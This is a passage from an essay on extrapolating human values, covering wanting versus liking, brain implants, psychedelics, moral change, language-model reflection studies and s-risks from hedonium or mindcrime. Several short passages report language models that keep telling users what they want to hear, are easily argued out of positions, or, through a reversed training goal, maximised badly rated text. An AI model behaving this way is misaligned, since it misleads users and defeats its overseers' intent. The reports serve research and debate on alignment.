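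The distinction between wanting and liking creates a problem for any extrapolation that gives people a taste of bliss and observes whether they go back for more. If the experience strengthened their wanting, they would go back even if they enjoyed it less each time. Someone whose liking increased but whose wanting did not might never return, and the procedure would wrongly record that she did not care for the experience. To avoid both errors, the extrapolation would have to model what people felt and what they thought of the experience, as well as what they did.

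This evidence doesn't refute hedonism. A hedonist can agree that compulsive pressing is worthless without pleasure, and ask for a device that acts on the hedonic hotspots instead. The evidence also leaves open Dai's suggestion that we might choose bliss if we knew how it felt, as long as learning how it feels doesn't also create a craving for it.

### Implants for depression

Doctors now implant electrodes in the brain to relieve severe depression, which is the closest thing in medicine to the mild form of wireheading. Doctors usually set the current, and the aim is for patients to resume their lives. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers*, followed 26 patients whom other treatments had failed. Half improved substantially, including nine (35%) whose depression went into remission. These figures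 come from a phase in which everyone knew the current was on, so hope may account for part of the improvement.

The patients also became less anxious and reported a better quality of life. Their capacity to enjoy things rose too, but the increase was not statistically significant after correction. If larger studies find the same pattern, the implants may work more by relieving misery than by adding pleasure. A person can welcome that relief without being any more inclined to want hedonium.

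On November 24, 2026, a team at Zhejiang University announced better results from an implant that adjusts its stimulation in response to brain activity. All six patients improved, and five went into remission, within one to eight weeks, according to Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026). The study had no control group, and five remissions in six patients is compatible with a true remission rate anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. *The neuroanatomy and connectivity of the ventral striatum and ventral capsule area* (2026) notes that randomized trials comparing real with sham stimulation have not shown a consistent benefit. Doctors cannot yet reliably lift a depressed person's mood with an electrode, let alone produce lasting bliss in a healthy person.

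### Brains that are partly joined

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006 and joined at the head, are the best-known natural case of linked brains. Scans show a bridge of tissue between their thalami. In one test, doctors covered one twin's eyes and flashed a light in her sister's. Electrodes on the first twin's scalp recorded a response over her visual cortex. This suggests that visual signals cross the bridge, but the electrodes may have picked up activity from her sister's brain. Even a response in her own brain would not prove that she saw anything.

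Most of the striking claims about the twins come from their family and from journalists. In *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind?* (2011), Susan Dominus reported that Krista liked ketchup but Tatiana did not. The family discovered this when Tatiana tried to scrape ketchup off her own tongue while only Krista was eating it. If the story is accurate, both girls tasted the ketchup but only Krista liked it. Relatives also believe that the twins can share thoughts without speaking. That is much harder to establish, because two children who have spent every moment together could often guess each other's thoughts.

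The twins have different personalities and think of themselves as two people, which gives some support to the view that people could share experiences without becoming one person. But we cannot infer from their case how two adults would react to a new connection, because the twins have never lived without theirs.

Split-brain patients provide evidence about dividing minds rather than merging them, because surgeons have cut the main connection between the halves of their brains. In the 1970s, Joseph LeDoux, Donald Wilson and Michael Gazzaniga studied a teenager known as P.S., whose right hemisphere could not speak but could spell with letter tiles. When they asked what job he wanted, he said draughtsman. When they asked only his right hemisphere, his left hand spelled out "automobile race". This is an experimental result, but it comes from one unusual patient, since few right hemispheres have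 that much language.

Yair Pinto and colleagues argued against the view that the operation leaves two people in one skull in *Split Brain: Divided Perception but Undivided Consciousness* (2017). They tested two patients who could not compare a picture on the left with one on the right. Yet both patients could report that something had appeared on either side, and where, whether they answered aloud or with either hand. Their perception seemed to be divided, but control of their responses did not. Unity may therefore have several parts that can separate, as Danaher and Petersen's distinction between rational and phenomenological unity would suggest. If so, joining two brains might unite their perceptions but not their ambitions, or the reverse.

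Artificial links between human brains are still extremely crude. In a 2019 experiment called BrainNet, Linxing Jiang and colleagues had groups of three people play a game similar to Tetris. Two players could see the whole screen and decided whether a falling block should rotate. A computer read each decision through electrodes on their scalps and sent it to the third player's brain as a magnetic pulse, which the third player saw as a flash of light if the answer was yes. The groups chose correctly about 81% of the time. The third player received only a yes or no from each of the others and shared none of their experience.

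### Losing the sense of self

Some people who take psychedelic drugs report "ego dissolution", in which the boundary between themselves and the world seems to disappear. In a study published in 2006, Roland Griffiths and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University gave psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, to 36 volunteers who had never taken a hallucinogen. Most had what the researchers classed as a mystical experience, which includes a sense of unity with everything. Two months later, 67% rated the session among the five most meaningful experiences of their lives, and 58% still did after 14 months. About a third felt strong or extreme fear at some point during the session.

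All the volunteers already took part in religious or spiritual activities, and the researchers had prepared them carefully. Conditions are often worse outside a laboratory. In 2016 Theresa Carbonaro and colleagues surveyed 1,993 people about their most difficult experience with psilocybin mushrooms. Eleven percent had put themselves or others at risk of physical harm. Among those whose experience was more than a year old, nearly 8% had sought treatment for lasting psychological symptoms. Even so, 84% of all respondents thought they had benefited.

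Meditation can have similar effects, which sometimes last. For *The Varieties of Contemplative Experience* (2017), Jared Lindahl, Willoughby Britton and colleagues interviewed 60 Western Buddhists about difficulties they had met in meditation. Some had lost the feeling of being a separate self, or of carrying out their own actions. This could be a welcome sign of progress or a terrifying loss that left someone unable to work. Some people's difficulties continued for years. The researchers had looked for people with difficulties, so their study is weak evidence of how common these experiences are.

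A psychiatrist might diagnose the same feeling of detachment as depersonalisation, which was one of the complaints of Portenoy's patient. How people interpret the feeling seems to depend partly on what they expected and whether they can still look after themselves. In nearly all these cases the person keeps her memories, her name and her ability to describe what happened. She has lost the feeling of being a self, but a member of a narrow hivemind would lose much more.

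### Trusting the people who come back

A person who returns from one of these states and recommends it has shown that the state is possible and that someone can value it afterwards. Her recommendation doesn't show whether she now judges better than she did before, and reports from people like her can mislead even if everyone is honest. Suppose that 100 people try a drug, and 60 are glad they did and 40 are sorry. If a survey reaches 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, its respondents will be 48 satisfied people and 8 dissatisfied ones, so about 86% will recommend the drug. Surveys that recruit through groups of enthusiasts are likely to have this bias, while studies of harm can have the opposite one.

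The state may also distort the judgment directly. Portenoy's patient kept changing her mind about the stimulator, so her verdict depended on when somebody asked her. It would help to ask people during the experience, after the craving had gone, and again a year later. If their answers agreed, a passing mood would be a less likely explanation, but the experience could still have permanently changed what they valued. The 84% who felt they had benefited from a terrible experience may have learned something from it, or may have needed to make sense of it.

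Other people can provide a partial check. Griffiths and colleagues asked the volunteers' friends, relatives and coworkers to rate the volunteers' behaviour and attitudes, and the ratings improved slightly after psilocybin. That makes it less likely that the volunteers only imagined the benefits. But friends judge by the standards they already have. They can confirm that someone has become kinder or calmer. If she stopped caring about her friends because she no longer believed in separate people, they would probably rate her as worse, whether or not she was right.

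## Past moral change, and what present horror is evidence of

Friends who judge a changed person by their old standards are much like an earlier generation judging a later one. In 2004 Yudkowsky asked how Americans of 1800 would have reacted to the America of 2000. Abolitionists might have been glad that slavery had ended, but he thought most of them would have recoiled from interracial marriage and might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to this. He concluded that something about even a good future is "guaranteed" to horrify us. He also expected future people to be horrified by practices that seem harmless to us, as slavery once seemed harmless to many. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school.

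### How far values have moved

Gallup has asked Americans about marriage between Black and white people since 1958. Approval rose from 4% that year to 20% in 1968, 64% in 1997 and 94% in 2021, according to Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021). Gallup's *Record-High 86% Approve of Black-White Marriages* reports that disapproval was more common than approval until 1983. The Supreme Court legalised these marriages nationwide in 1967, about thirty years before most Americans approved of them.

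Only some of the change came from younger people replacing older ones who died. In 1991, 64% of adults under 30 approved of interracial marriage, as did 56% of those aged 30 to 49 and 27% of those aged 50 and over. In 2021, 91% of those aged 50 and over approved. They had all been at least 20 in 1991, when no age group was above 64%, so many of them must have changed their minds, or at least what they would tell a pollster. Behaviour changed too. Axios' *The rise of interracial marriage* (2022) puts the interracial share of married couples at 3% in 1967 and 20% in 2022, though these figures probably describe new marriages rather than all existing ones.

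People who changed their own minds are a closer parallel to extrapolation than people whose grandchildren disagreed with them. But the polls do not show what changed their minds. It could have been argument, the new law, meeting such couples, or a wish to fit in. One of Armstrong's readers proposed accepting a later self's values only if that self would convince the earlier one in a fair argument. When another reader wondered how many racists would be convinced that way, the first accepted that some might not be, and that their extrapolated values would then still be racist. If experience changed more minds than argument did, this test would have rejected one of the clearest moral improvements on record.

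Evidence about earlier centuries is much less direct. *ProgressGym* (2024) trained a series of language models on writing from the 13th to the 21st century and compared the values they expressed. Values mostly changed gradually, but they sometimes shifted sharply or returned to an earlier state. The models were similar throughout on one group of measures, which covered the basic foundations of morality. This fits the idea that people keep many of their basic concerns but change how they apply them. However, few people in the 13th century could write, so the early models are weak evidence of what most people valued.

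Surveys also suggest that people are bad at judging whether morality has declined. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) cites repeated polls, including the cross-national World Values Survey, in which people's ratings of the morality of their own time have stayed fairly stable. Yet people consistently believe that others used to be kinder and more honest. In an experiment with 240 participants, some talked to a language model trained only on pre-1930 text and tried to predict its moral judgments, while others did the same tasks with a modern model. Using the older model weakened participants' belief in moral decline, compared with using the modern one.

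Each generation rates its neighbours by its own standards, so ratings can stay stable while values change. Many Americans in 1958 would have called a man decent and kind even if he wanted to keep interracial marriage illegal. But if people wrongly see moral decline over the past century, we should be cautious about trusting their sense that a much stranger future would be a decline.

### A real loss, or only a strange one

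People who feel horror at an extrapolated future might be noticing that it lacks something valuable, or they might be reacting to its unfamiliarity and judging it by the standards of their own time. Checking whether the horror fades as people get used to its object doesn't reliably tell these apart, because people also get used to real evils. Disapproval of interracial marriage faded as such marriages became more common, as one would expect if it had come from unfamiliarity. But slavery also seemed normal to many people who grew up with it, and their lack of horror was no evidence that it was harmless.

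It helps more to ask the horrified person what she thinks would be lost. Someone who opposed interracial marriage because he expected the couples to be miserable was making a prediction, and could find out it was wrong. Someone horrified by hedonium might say that it would contain no friendships and nobody who understood anything, and she would probably be right. But an opponent of interracial marriage could also name something that would disappear, such as a racially separate society, and we think its disappearance was good. Being right about what would be lost therefore doesn't settle whether it was worth keeping.

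Another of Armstrong's readers suggested that our values are based on experience, which limits how far we can extrapolate them to experiences we have never had. Nobody has been part of a merged mind, so our revulsion at the idea may be as poorly informed as attraction to it would be.

Past cases of mistaken horror are also weaker evidence against present horror than they first appear, because the people who judge them mistaken already hold the later values. Even if values had drifted at random, each generation would see history moving towards its own opinions and conclude that its ancestors' horror at the modern world had been mistaken. But we can recognise some moral progress without relying on modern standards. Enslaved people objected to slavery at the time, and their owners would have made the same objections if anyone had enslaved them, so we can see that the owners were ignoring something.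 It is harder to find anyone now who has a comparable complaint about the lack of hedonium, though people in severe pain have one about the lack of relief.

### Extending values and replacing the people who hold them

The end of slavery and of laws against interracial marriage gave more people a freedom and family life that others already had and valued. An American of 1800 might have hated these changes, but he would have known what liberty and marriage were. By contrast, hedonium would eliminate the people who hold our values, a complete merger would end them as separate persons, and posthuman conversion might replace them with beings whose values are unlike ours. Many opponents of interracial marriage lived to see it become common, and Gallup could poll them again, but after a merger of all humanity, nobody from before would remain to judge the result.

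Some past changes, though, abandoned values instead of extending them. The ancient Greeks' admiration for glorious death in combat has mostly gone, and a devout Christian of 1800 might have thought that a secular country had lost the only thing that ultimately mattered. The people who hold a set of values have also always been replaced, as everyone alive in 1800 was by 2000. But those people raised their successors, passed on a great deal to them, and lived alongside them long enough to argue. Posthumans who developed gradually from human beings might have a similar relation to us. Hedonium would not, because it would contain nobody who could inherit anything. The historical record therefore gives us more reason to doubt our horror at gradual posthuman change than at hedonium.

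### When careful people went wrong

Extending an accepted principle can also lead to a terrible conclusion. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to one that Virginia could sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman whom a state institution had labelled "feeble-minded". Oliver Wendell Holmes, one of the country's most admired judges, wrote that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was broad enough to cover the operation. The only dissenter, Pierce Butler, wrote no opinion, so the judges left no written argument against the ruling.

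Aristotle, who thought about ethics as carefully as anyone in the ancient world, argued in his *Politics* that some people are slaves by nature. He and Holmes both relied on false beliefs, Aristotle about some people's capacity to reason and Holmes about heredity. Better information might have corrected these beliefs, so their mistakes are stronger evidence against ordinary reflection than against extrapolation with full information. But Holmes also thought that the state could override a woman's control of her own body for the public good, and facts about heredity would not have settled whether it could.

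Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are brilliant, cautious and afraid of making a mistake. They have studied decision theory and evolutionary psychology, but still want to subordinate women to men and destroy the United States. He would advise them to use CEV, which would extrapolate everyone else's values along with theirs, and he decides to follow the same advice himself. If CEV worked as he hopes, the result would probably horrify the programmers. A procedure that never horrified its users would leave terrible values in place if its users started with them.

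### How much horror should lower confidence

Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and approve it or stop it, and such a person would need to know how much weight to give to horror. Bayes' theorem shows how to work this out. All the numbers that follow are invented for illustration. Suppose that an extrapolation is 90% likely to be right, in the sense that we would be correct to follow it. Suppose also that right results horrify us half the time and failed ones 95% of the time. Of 1,000 such extrapolations, 900 would be right and 450 of those would horrify us. The other 100 would be failures, and 95 of those would horrify us. So if a result horrifies us, the chance that it is right is

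450 / (450 + 95) ≈ 83%.

Horror lowers our confidence, but not by much, because we began with strong reasons to trust the procedure. Other assumptions give different answers:

| Confidence before | Right results that horrify us | Failed results that horrify us | Confidence after horror |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 95% | 83% |
| 90% | 95% | 99% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 95% | 34% |
| 90% | 10% | 60% | 60% |

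In the second row nearly every result horrifies us, so our horror is almost no evidence that the extrapolation failed. This is close to the situation Yudkowsky describes, though he claimed only that *something* about a good future would horrify us. The Americans of 1800 would have hated some things about 2000 and been delighted by others, such as how few children died. Finding nothing we cared about in an extrapolated future would be a rarer reaction, and the last row may describe it better. In that row, horror is six times as common among failures as among right results, and confidence falls to 60%.

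A lack of horror could be more informative. On the first row's assumptions, we would be calm about 450 right results and only five failures, so calm would raise our confidence that a result is right from 90% to about 99%.

The strength of this evidence also depends on whether people react independently. If ten people were all horrified, and each reacted independently at the first row's rates, confidence would fall from 90% to about 1%. But people alive today have similar brains and grew up with many of the same ideas, so once we know that one of them is horrified, we should expect the others to be, and the tenth reaction adds very little. Horror shared by people from very different cultures would be better evidence than the same amount of horror within one culture.

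### Moral reflection by language models

Nobody knows the real rates, because we can't observe people reflecting for a thousand years. Language models can do many rounds of moral discussion quickly, and researchers have begun to study what views they end up with. The closest experiment to moral reflection is *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025), in which two or three copies of the same model discussed moral dilemmas for six rounds and then reflected privately. The experiment was run on six different models. In dilemmas about directly harming one person to help more people, such as pushing someone to their death to save five, the discussions made the models more accepting of the harm. The odds of a higher rating rose by about 80%.

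Armstrong's imagined selves also became more utilitarian at first, and human groups shift in the same direction when they discuss such cases. But earlier research found that human groups shift because they become more sensitive to consequences, whereas some of the models gave less weight to moral rules and others became more impartial. A model could therefore correctly predict the outcome of a human discussion and still be a poor guide to what people would conclude about a new question.

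In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) studied longer conversations, in which copies of a model exchanged 60 messages. Several models settled into what Anthropic, an AI company, has called "spiritual bliss", a state of profuse gratitude and increasingly abstract spiritual language. This is weak evidence that reflection leads towards bliss or the loss of self, because the conversations were open-ended and the models were not trying to work out what is right. All eight models that the researchers surveyed without any prior conversation already agreed that the highest state of consciousness transcends the ego. The models also share much of their training data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who had reflected separately.

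Models also differ in how readily they stop revising their own instructions. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models repeatedly rewrite the standing instructions that shape their replies, and stop when they found no reason to continue. Across 54 runs, stopping depended more on the model than on the goal it was given. Two Claude models stopped every time. GPT-4o stopped in only 11% of its runs, and Stroganov extended one of the remaining runs to 101 rounds. Honesty, clarity and curiosity remained in all six models' instructions, but he did not measure whether the models behaved accordingly.

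Even when models settle, the procedure may be responsible. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found that models' performance levels off when researchers repeatedly tell them to correct their answers morally. The paper attributes this to the repeated instruction, which keeps activating the same moral concepts. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a model by rewarding the moral arguments that the model itself judged best. It became more decisive and less affected by the order of the options. But it still tended to tell users what they wanted to hear, and rewording a question could still change its answer. Someone who saw only the improved consistency might have thought its judgment had improved.

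Models can also be easy to persuade. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), pairs of different models debated moral dilemmas and requests that raised safety concerns. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. The study did not measure whether these changes were for the better.

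The most serious problem is that models do not change their minds as people do. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, used data from 526 American voters who met in 2019 to discuss politics after reading balanced briefings. They told five models to play these voters and gave them the same briefings. On a scale from 0 to 10, the real voters' hostility to the opposing party fell by 0.21. Hostility rose by 0.50 among the voters GPT-5.1 played. With three other models it fell five to seven times as much as among the real voters, and with the fifth it hardly changed. The comparison is not quite fair, because the real voters had also talked to one another. But when the researchers gave two of the models articles on subjects such as chess and the history of pasta instead of the briefings, hostility fell by 0.75 with both. Even a change in the right direction may therefore have little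 to do with the arguments a model has read.

Giving the models more detail about each person has not solved this. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) describes an experiment that matched each participant with a model given that person's demographic details and personality traits. The models did not reproduce the participants' beliefs even before discussion began. Simulating a whole population adds another problem. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) tested characters based on World Values Survey profiles. Few of the characters' values changed during repeated conversations, but combinations of values that were rare in the survey became more common among them. A procedure like CEV would have to get the distribution of these combinations right, since it gives weight to how many people hold each wish.

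## When the outcome would be an s-risk, and by whose values

Even an extrapolation that predicted everyone's wishes perfectly could lead to a future that many people would call a catastrophe. Some of them might mean that humanity had wasted its chances and others that the future was full of suffering, and either can be true without the other.

### Lost potential and astronomical suffering

In 2002 Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy intelligent life that originated on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". If such a risk comes true, the result is an existential catastrophe. Extinction is the clearest case, but a permanent worldwide dictatorship could also qualify, even if billions of people survived.

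Daniel (2017), in *S-risks*, builds on Bostrom's suggestion that we compare risks by their scope (how many individuals they affect) and their severity (how bad they are for each one). A fatal car crash is severe but affects few people. Daniel defines s-risks as the risks with the largest scope and severity, which would bring severe suffering on a cosmic scale, far exceeding all the suffering that has ever existed on Earth. Baumann (2017) gives much the same definition and compares s-risks to factory farming, which people created because they wanted cheap meat and didn't care enough about the animals' suffering, not because they wanted animals to suffer.

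David Althaus and Lukas Gloor set a different threshold in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016). The suffering has to be significant compared with all the future suffering we expect and could do something about. Suppose Earth's history so far contains one unit of suffering and we expect a million more. An event that added a thousand units would cause a thousand times as much suffering as Earth has seen, but it would increase the expected total by only 0.1%, so it might not count as an s-risk by this standard. Baumann's *S-risk FAQ* (2017) also uses the relative threshold.

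Both thresholds concern the amount of suffering, not the proportion of beings who suffer. Althaus and Gloor imagine a future with 10³⁵ happy beings and 10²⁵ unhappy ones. About one being in ten billion would be unhappy, but there would be more than a million billion times as many unhappy beings as there are people alive now. They count this as an s-risk. They don't count it as an existential risk, because the future would still be close to the best humanity could achieve. Someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for so much misery would count it as both an s-risk and an existential risk.

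Rozas (2023), in *Tobias Baumann, Avoiding the Worst*, objects to defining s-risks by total suffering. Totals can mislead, since enough mild headaches would add up to more suffering than the agony of a million people. Daniel's requirement that the suffering be severe avoids this problem.

### Why a universe of bliss is not an s-risk

If hedonium worked as its makers intended, nothing in it would suffer, so it would not be an s-risk by either threshold, however much of the universe it filled. A person who values friendship, knowledge and achievement as well as pleasure might still call it an existential catastrophe, because it would permanently rule out most of what she hoped for. A committed hedonist might think it a catastrophe if humanity filled the galaxies with ordinary lives instead. Both can appeal to Bostrom's definition, because they agree that losing humanity's potential would be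 terrible but disagree about what that potential is.

A wider definition of s-risk would let some people include hedonium. Daniel describes the worst outcomes as containing a lot of "disvalue", meaning features that we would want to avoid no matter what. Suppose we define an s-risk as a risk of severe disvalue of any kind, and score an empty universe at 0 and a flourishing civilisation at 100. Someone who scores hedonium at 5 thinks it a dreadful waste but still slightly better than nothing. Someone who finds it degrading might score it at −50 and prefer the empty universe. Only the second person could call hedonium an s-risk under the wider definition, although both would be horrified to see it replace the flourishing civilisation.

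The wider definition would lose much of the agreement that makes the idea of an s-risk useful. DiGiovanni points out in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* that most moral views hold that we should prevent severe suffering, but they differ on what is good. People who are unsure which view is right therefore have a special reason to work on preventing severe suffering, and people with opposing views can work on it together. If any severe disvalue counted, the same outcome could be an s-risk by one person's values and a utopia by another's. The narrower definition seems better, especially since people appalled by hedonium can already call it an existential catastrophe.

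However, the narrower definition includes suffering that its victims want. DiGiovanni writes mainly about involuntary suffering, but his definition does not require suffering to be involuntary. A universe full of people like the man in Sotala's "anti-wireheading" example would be an s-risk even if they all wanted their pain to continue.

### The same futures under different values

The table below assumes that everything works as intended, so the hedonium feels good, the merged mind is content, and the posthumans are conscious and do not suffer. On these assumptions, none of the outcomes is an s-risk by anyone's values.

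| Judged by | Hedonium everywhere | Everyone merged into one mind | Posthumans in place of humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present pluralist values | An existential catastrophe: pleasure survives, but friendship, knowledge and achievement do not | Probably an existential catastrophe: nobody remains to love or argue with | Good if the posthumans keep most of what we value, and a catastrophe if they keep none of it |
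| Hedonism | Close to the best possible future, because it contains the most pleasure | Good only if the merged mind enjoys more in total than separate people would | Good if the posthumans enjoy more than humans would, whatever else they lose |
| Suffering-focused ethics | Better than the present world, because nothing suffers, but on strict views no better than an empty universe | An improvement, because it ends war, loneliness and grief | An improvement, because the agony of human and animal bodies ends |
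| The extrapolated values | A success: on reflection, people put pleasure above everything else | A success: they no longer think separateness is worth what it costs | A success: they prefer posthuman lives to human ones |

The verdicts in the bottom row follow from the assumption that the extrapolation recommended these outcomes, so they are not independent evidence that the outcomes are good. They may also hide disagreement, since people who had come to prefer bliss could outvote someone who still valued friendship after the best possible reflection.

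Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views that give the prevention of suffering much more weight than other goals. On some of these views, happiness can make up for suffering, but only at a steep rate. If H is the amount of happiness in a future and S the amount of suffering, its value is

V = H − wS,

where w is the number of units of happiness needed to make up for one unit of suffering. Suppose that a human civilisation would contain 1,000 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, while a quieter society of posthumans who cannot suffer would contain 500 units of happiness. If w is 1, the human civilisation is nearly twice as good. If w is more than 50, the posthuman society is better, and if w is more than 100, the human civilisation is worse than nothing at all.

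On stricter views, which DiGiovanni calls lexical, no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering. Others hold that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral. People with these views have a strong reason to welcome a change that would end suffering, even if it would end much else that humans care about. But they have little reason to prefer hedonium to an empty universe. If making hedonium carried even a small risk of producing agony by mistake, they would consider the empty universe better. The machine in Metzinger's thought experiment comes close to the same conclusion.

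In a 2011 debate on Yudkowsky's proposal, Brian Tomasik, who writes about ways to reduce suffering, gave human extinction a value of about zero. He thought human survival might have negative value, because people might spread wildlife to other planets, create new kinds of minds that could suffer, or torture simulated people for fun. When another participant pointed out that wild animals might already be suffering elsewhere in the universe, Tomasik agreed that humans might one day rescue them, which could make survival good overall, but he doubted it. A hedonist in the debate said that if turning everything into pleasure was the best way to maximise happiness, people should get over their objections and let it happen. A third participant said he didn't want this and doubted that reflection would change his mind.

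Holding suffering-focused views does not commit people to trying to bring about extinction or hedonium. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which holds such views, urges people who share them to cooperate with those who want a large and flourishing future, and to concentrate on preventing its worst versions. It argues that other people's values are often legitimate too, and that both groups will achieve more by compromising than by opposing each other.

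Every verdict in the table also assumes that something keeps the machinery running. Alexey Turchin and a co-author think that cheap, addictive brain stimulation is very unlikely to cause human extinction directly, but that it could contribute to a collapse of civilisation if people stopped working, having children and looking after themselves. Hedonists would also consider this collapse bad, because it would end the pleasure.

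### When the result hurts and nobody notices

Making hedonium requires knowing which physical states feel good. A designer who confused wanting with liking, as neuroscientists once did with dopamine, could fill galaxies with unsatisfied craving.

DiGiovanni calls such errors near misses. An AI that doesn't care about minds has no particular reason to make them suffer, but one that cares about them and misunderstands happiness might create as many suffering minds as it could. He mentions a minor case at OpenAI, where researchers meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated badly. A bug reversed the goal, and the model learned to produce as much of that text as possible. People could notice the error by reading the text, but hedonium would produce no text to check.

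Using several designs would reduce the chance of a complete disaster without reducing the expected amount of suffering. If a designer is 99% sure of one theory of pleasure and uses it everywhere, there is a 1% chance that everything suffers. If she instead divides the universe equally among 100 designs, each based on a different theory with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, it is almost impossible for everything to suffer. But there is a 63% chance that at least one design fails, and 1% of the universe in agony would still be an s-risk. Someone who considers any astronomical amount of suffering unacceptable might prefer the single design.

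A merged mind could contain suffering that it did not know about. Baumann warns that large computations may include useful procedures that resemble the parts of our brains that produce pain. Daniel gives the example of "worker" subprograms that learn from suffering as people learn not to touch a hot plate. A mind with billions of people's memories would have to do much internal work, including settling conflicts between their desires. If some of the processes doing this work could suffer, the merged mind might still sincerely report that it was happy. The case of the split-brain patient P.S. suggests that spoken reports can leave out something happening in the same brain.

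How likely this is depends partly on how hard it is to build useful minds that do not suffer. DiGiovanni thinks most designers will probably do so if it is easy, but some may decide it isn't worth the effort if it is hard.

### Suffering caused by the extrapolation itself

To find out what people would want after long reflection, an AI might simulate them so accurately that the simulations were themselves people. Bostrom calls an AI's mistreatment of minds inside its own computations "mindcrime". If an AI simulated eight billion people for a thousand years, and repeated this a million times to see how much the results varied, the simulations would contain as much human life as a billion years on Earth at its present population. Many of the simulated people would lose someone they loved, and all of them would presumably cease to exist when the AI had finished.

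Yudkowsky hopes to avoid creating conscious simulations by predicting people in less detail. People can imagine one another without creating anyone new, and CEV requires predicting what humanity would broadly agree on, not what each person would decide. An AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would accept some proposal without modeling any of them in detail. But he worries that a ban on conscious simulations could bias the results or prevent the extrapolation from starting. It might also be impossible to predict people's views about which simulations are conscious without first settling that question.

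Full information creates a related difficulty. If people can't judge bliss without knowing what it feels like, the same is true of agony. An idealisation that gave everyone vivid knowledge of both would have to put someone, or an accurate copy of someone, through the agony. This would happen before the AI had a result to show anyone, so rejecting the result couldn't prevent it. An approximate forecast would avoid the suffering, but it would leave out the experience that was supposed to change people's minds about bliss.

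### Animals and artificial minds without a say

CEV starts from the wishes of the humans who are alive when it begins. Yudkowsky would let the extrapolated majority decide whether chimpanzees should count in the next round. The interests of animals and artificial minds would therefore count only as far as those humans cared about them after reflection. Women would be in the same position if CEV extrapolated only the wishes of men, as would everyone else if it extrapolated only those of the chief executive of the company that built the AI. Men might turn out to care a great deal about women's interests, but few women would want to depend on that.

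Humans' past treatment of animals is not reassuring. According to DiGiovanni, the number of land animals killed for meat rose to about 70 billion a year by 2020, roughly nine for every person. People also tend to care most about those who are close and similar to them, and an artificial mind might be less like us than any animal. Daniel warns that the first artificial minds able to suffer may be unable to use language, so we might make vast numbers of them without noticing their distress. A civilisation that loved nature could also seed other planets with life and leave the animals that evolved there to hunger, disease and predators. A badly cleaned spacecraft might also carry microbes to a planet where they evolved into animals over a very long time.

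Humans might correct all this by reflecting. Many people who eat meat already dislike what happens on factory farms, and an extrapolation that gave weight to their discomfort might give animals strong protection. This hope is reasonable, but if it proved wrong, the animals would suffer the consequences and have no way to prevent them.

It is not clear how to include animals. If an AI extrapolated a chicken until it could understand moral arguments, the result would no longer have much to do with the chicken. Yudkowsky sees the same problem with human babies. A six-month-old does not wish to become an adult, so an AI that faithfully extrapolated only the baby's own mind might produce a "super-infant" instead of a grown person. It might be better to extrapolate only humans but require the AI to give weight to interests that animals already have, such as avoiding pain. Programmers who did this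 would be settling a moral question in advance, which Yudkowsky wanted to avoid, but they would also be settling one if they left animals out.

Greater concern for animals and artificial minds could also backfire. DiGiovanni notes that people who valued such lives might create many more of them, and some of those lives would be miserable. If an AI's training had gone slightly wrong, caring about more kinds of minds would also give it more kinds to harm by mistake.

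### Cruelty that survives reflection

Yudkowsky describes a case in which CEV permits torture even though the procedure works as intended. In this case, only 20% of people are kind, or would become kind if the AI extrapolated them. The other 80% are too selfish to vote for anything that would hurt themselves, but they might vote to let anyone with enough computing power use it however they liked, including to create and torture innocent minds. This rule would not hurt the majority, and its victims would have no votes because they would not exist yet. The majority might then take away the kind minority's votes, or arrange for the minority to grow up selfish too.

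He calls this "a real possibility" under CEV but refuses to forbid it in the design. He argues that an AI can learn that people have certain rights only by consulting people, and that programmers who wrote their own list of rights into it would be taking over the world. If he wrote down ten rights, he would expect to get at least three wrong. He guesses that whatever replaced CEV would include a bill of rights, chosen by humanity rather than by him.

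This is a better argument against writing a long list of rights than against a single rule that nobody may create minds in order to torture them. The rule might be hard to phrase, but it is difficult to imagine decent people regretting its purpose. Yudkowsky could answer that his imaginary al-Qaeda programmers would feel just as certain about a rule of their own. But their rule would be about how other people should live, and they would have to impose it on people who objected, whereas a ban on torturing created minds would restrict only people who wanted to torture them.

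Yudkowsky has two reasons for hoping that the case will not arise. One is that most people seem to wish they were better than they are, though he admits this is only intuition. The other is that hatreds tend to cancel out, because two peoples who hate each other wish for opposite things, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. This may work when both groups have a say, but it doesn't protect a group that nearly everyone hates, or minds that have no say.

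Some cruelty may even grow stronger under reflection. Fred's extrapolated self did not want to kill Steve, because Fred disapproved of hatred. But many people believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, beyond anything needed to reform them or deter others, and consider this part of justice. Making these people more like who they wish to be might lead them to apply that belief more consistently. DiGiovanni thinks that such values have appeared too regularly throughout history to have arisen by chance, and that they may well last into the distant future unless people argue against them.

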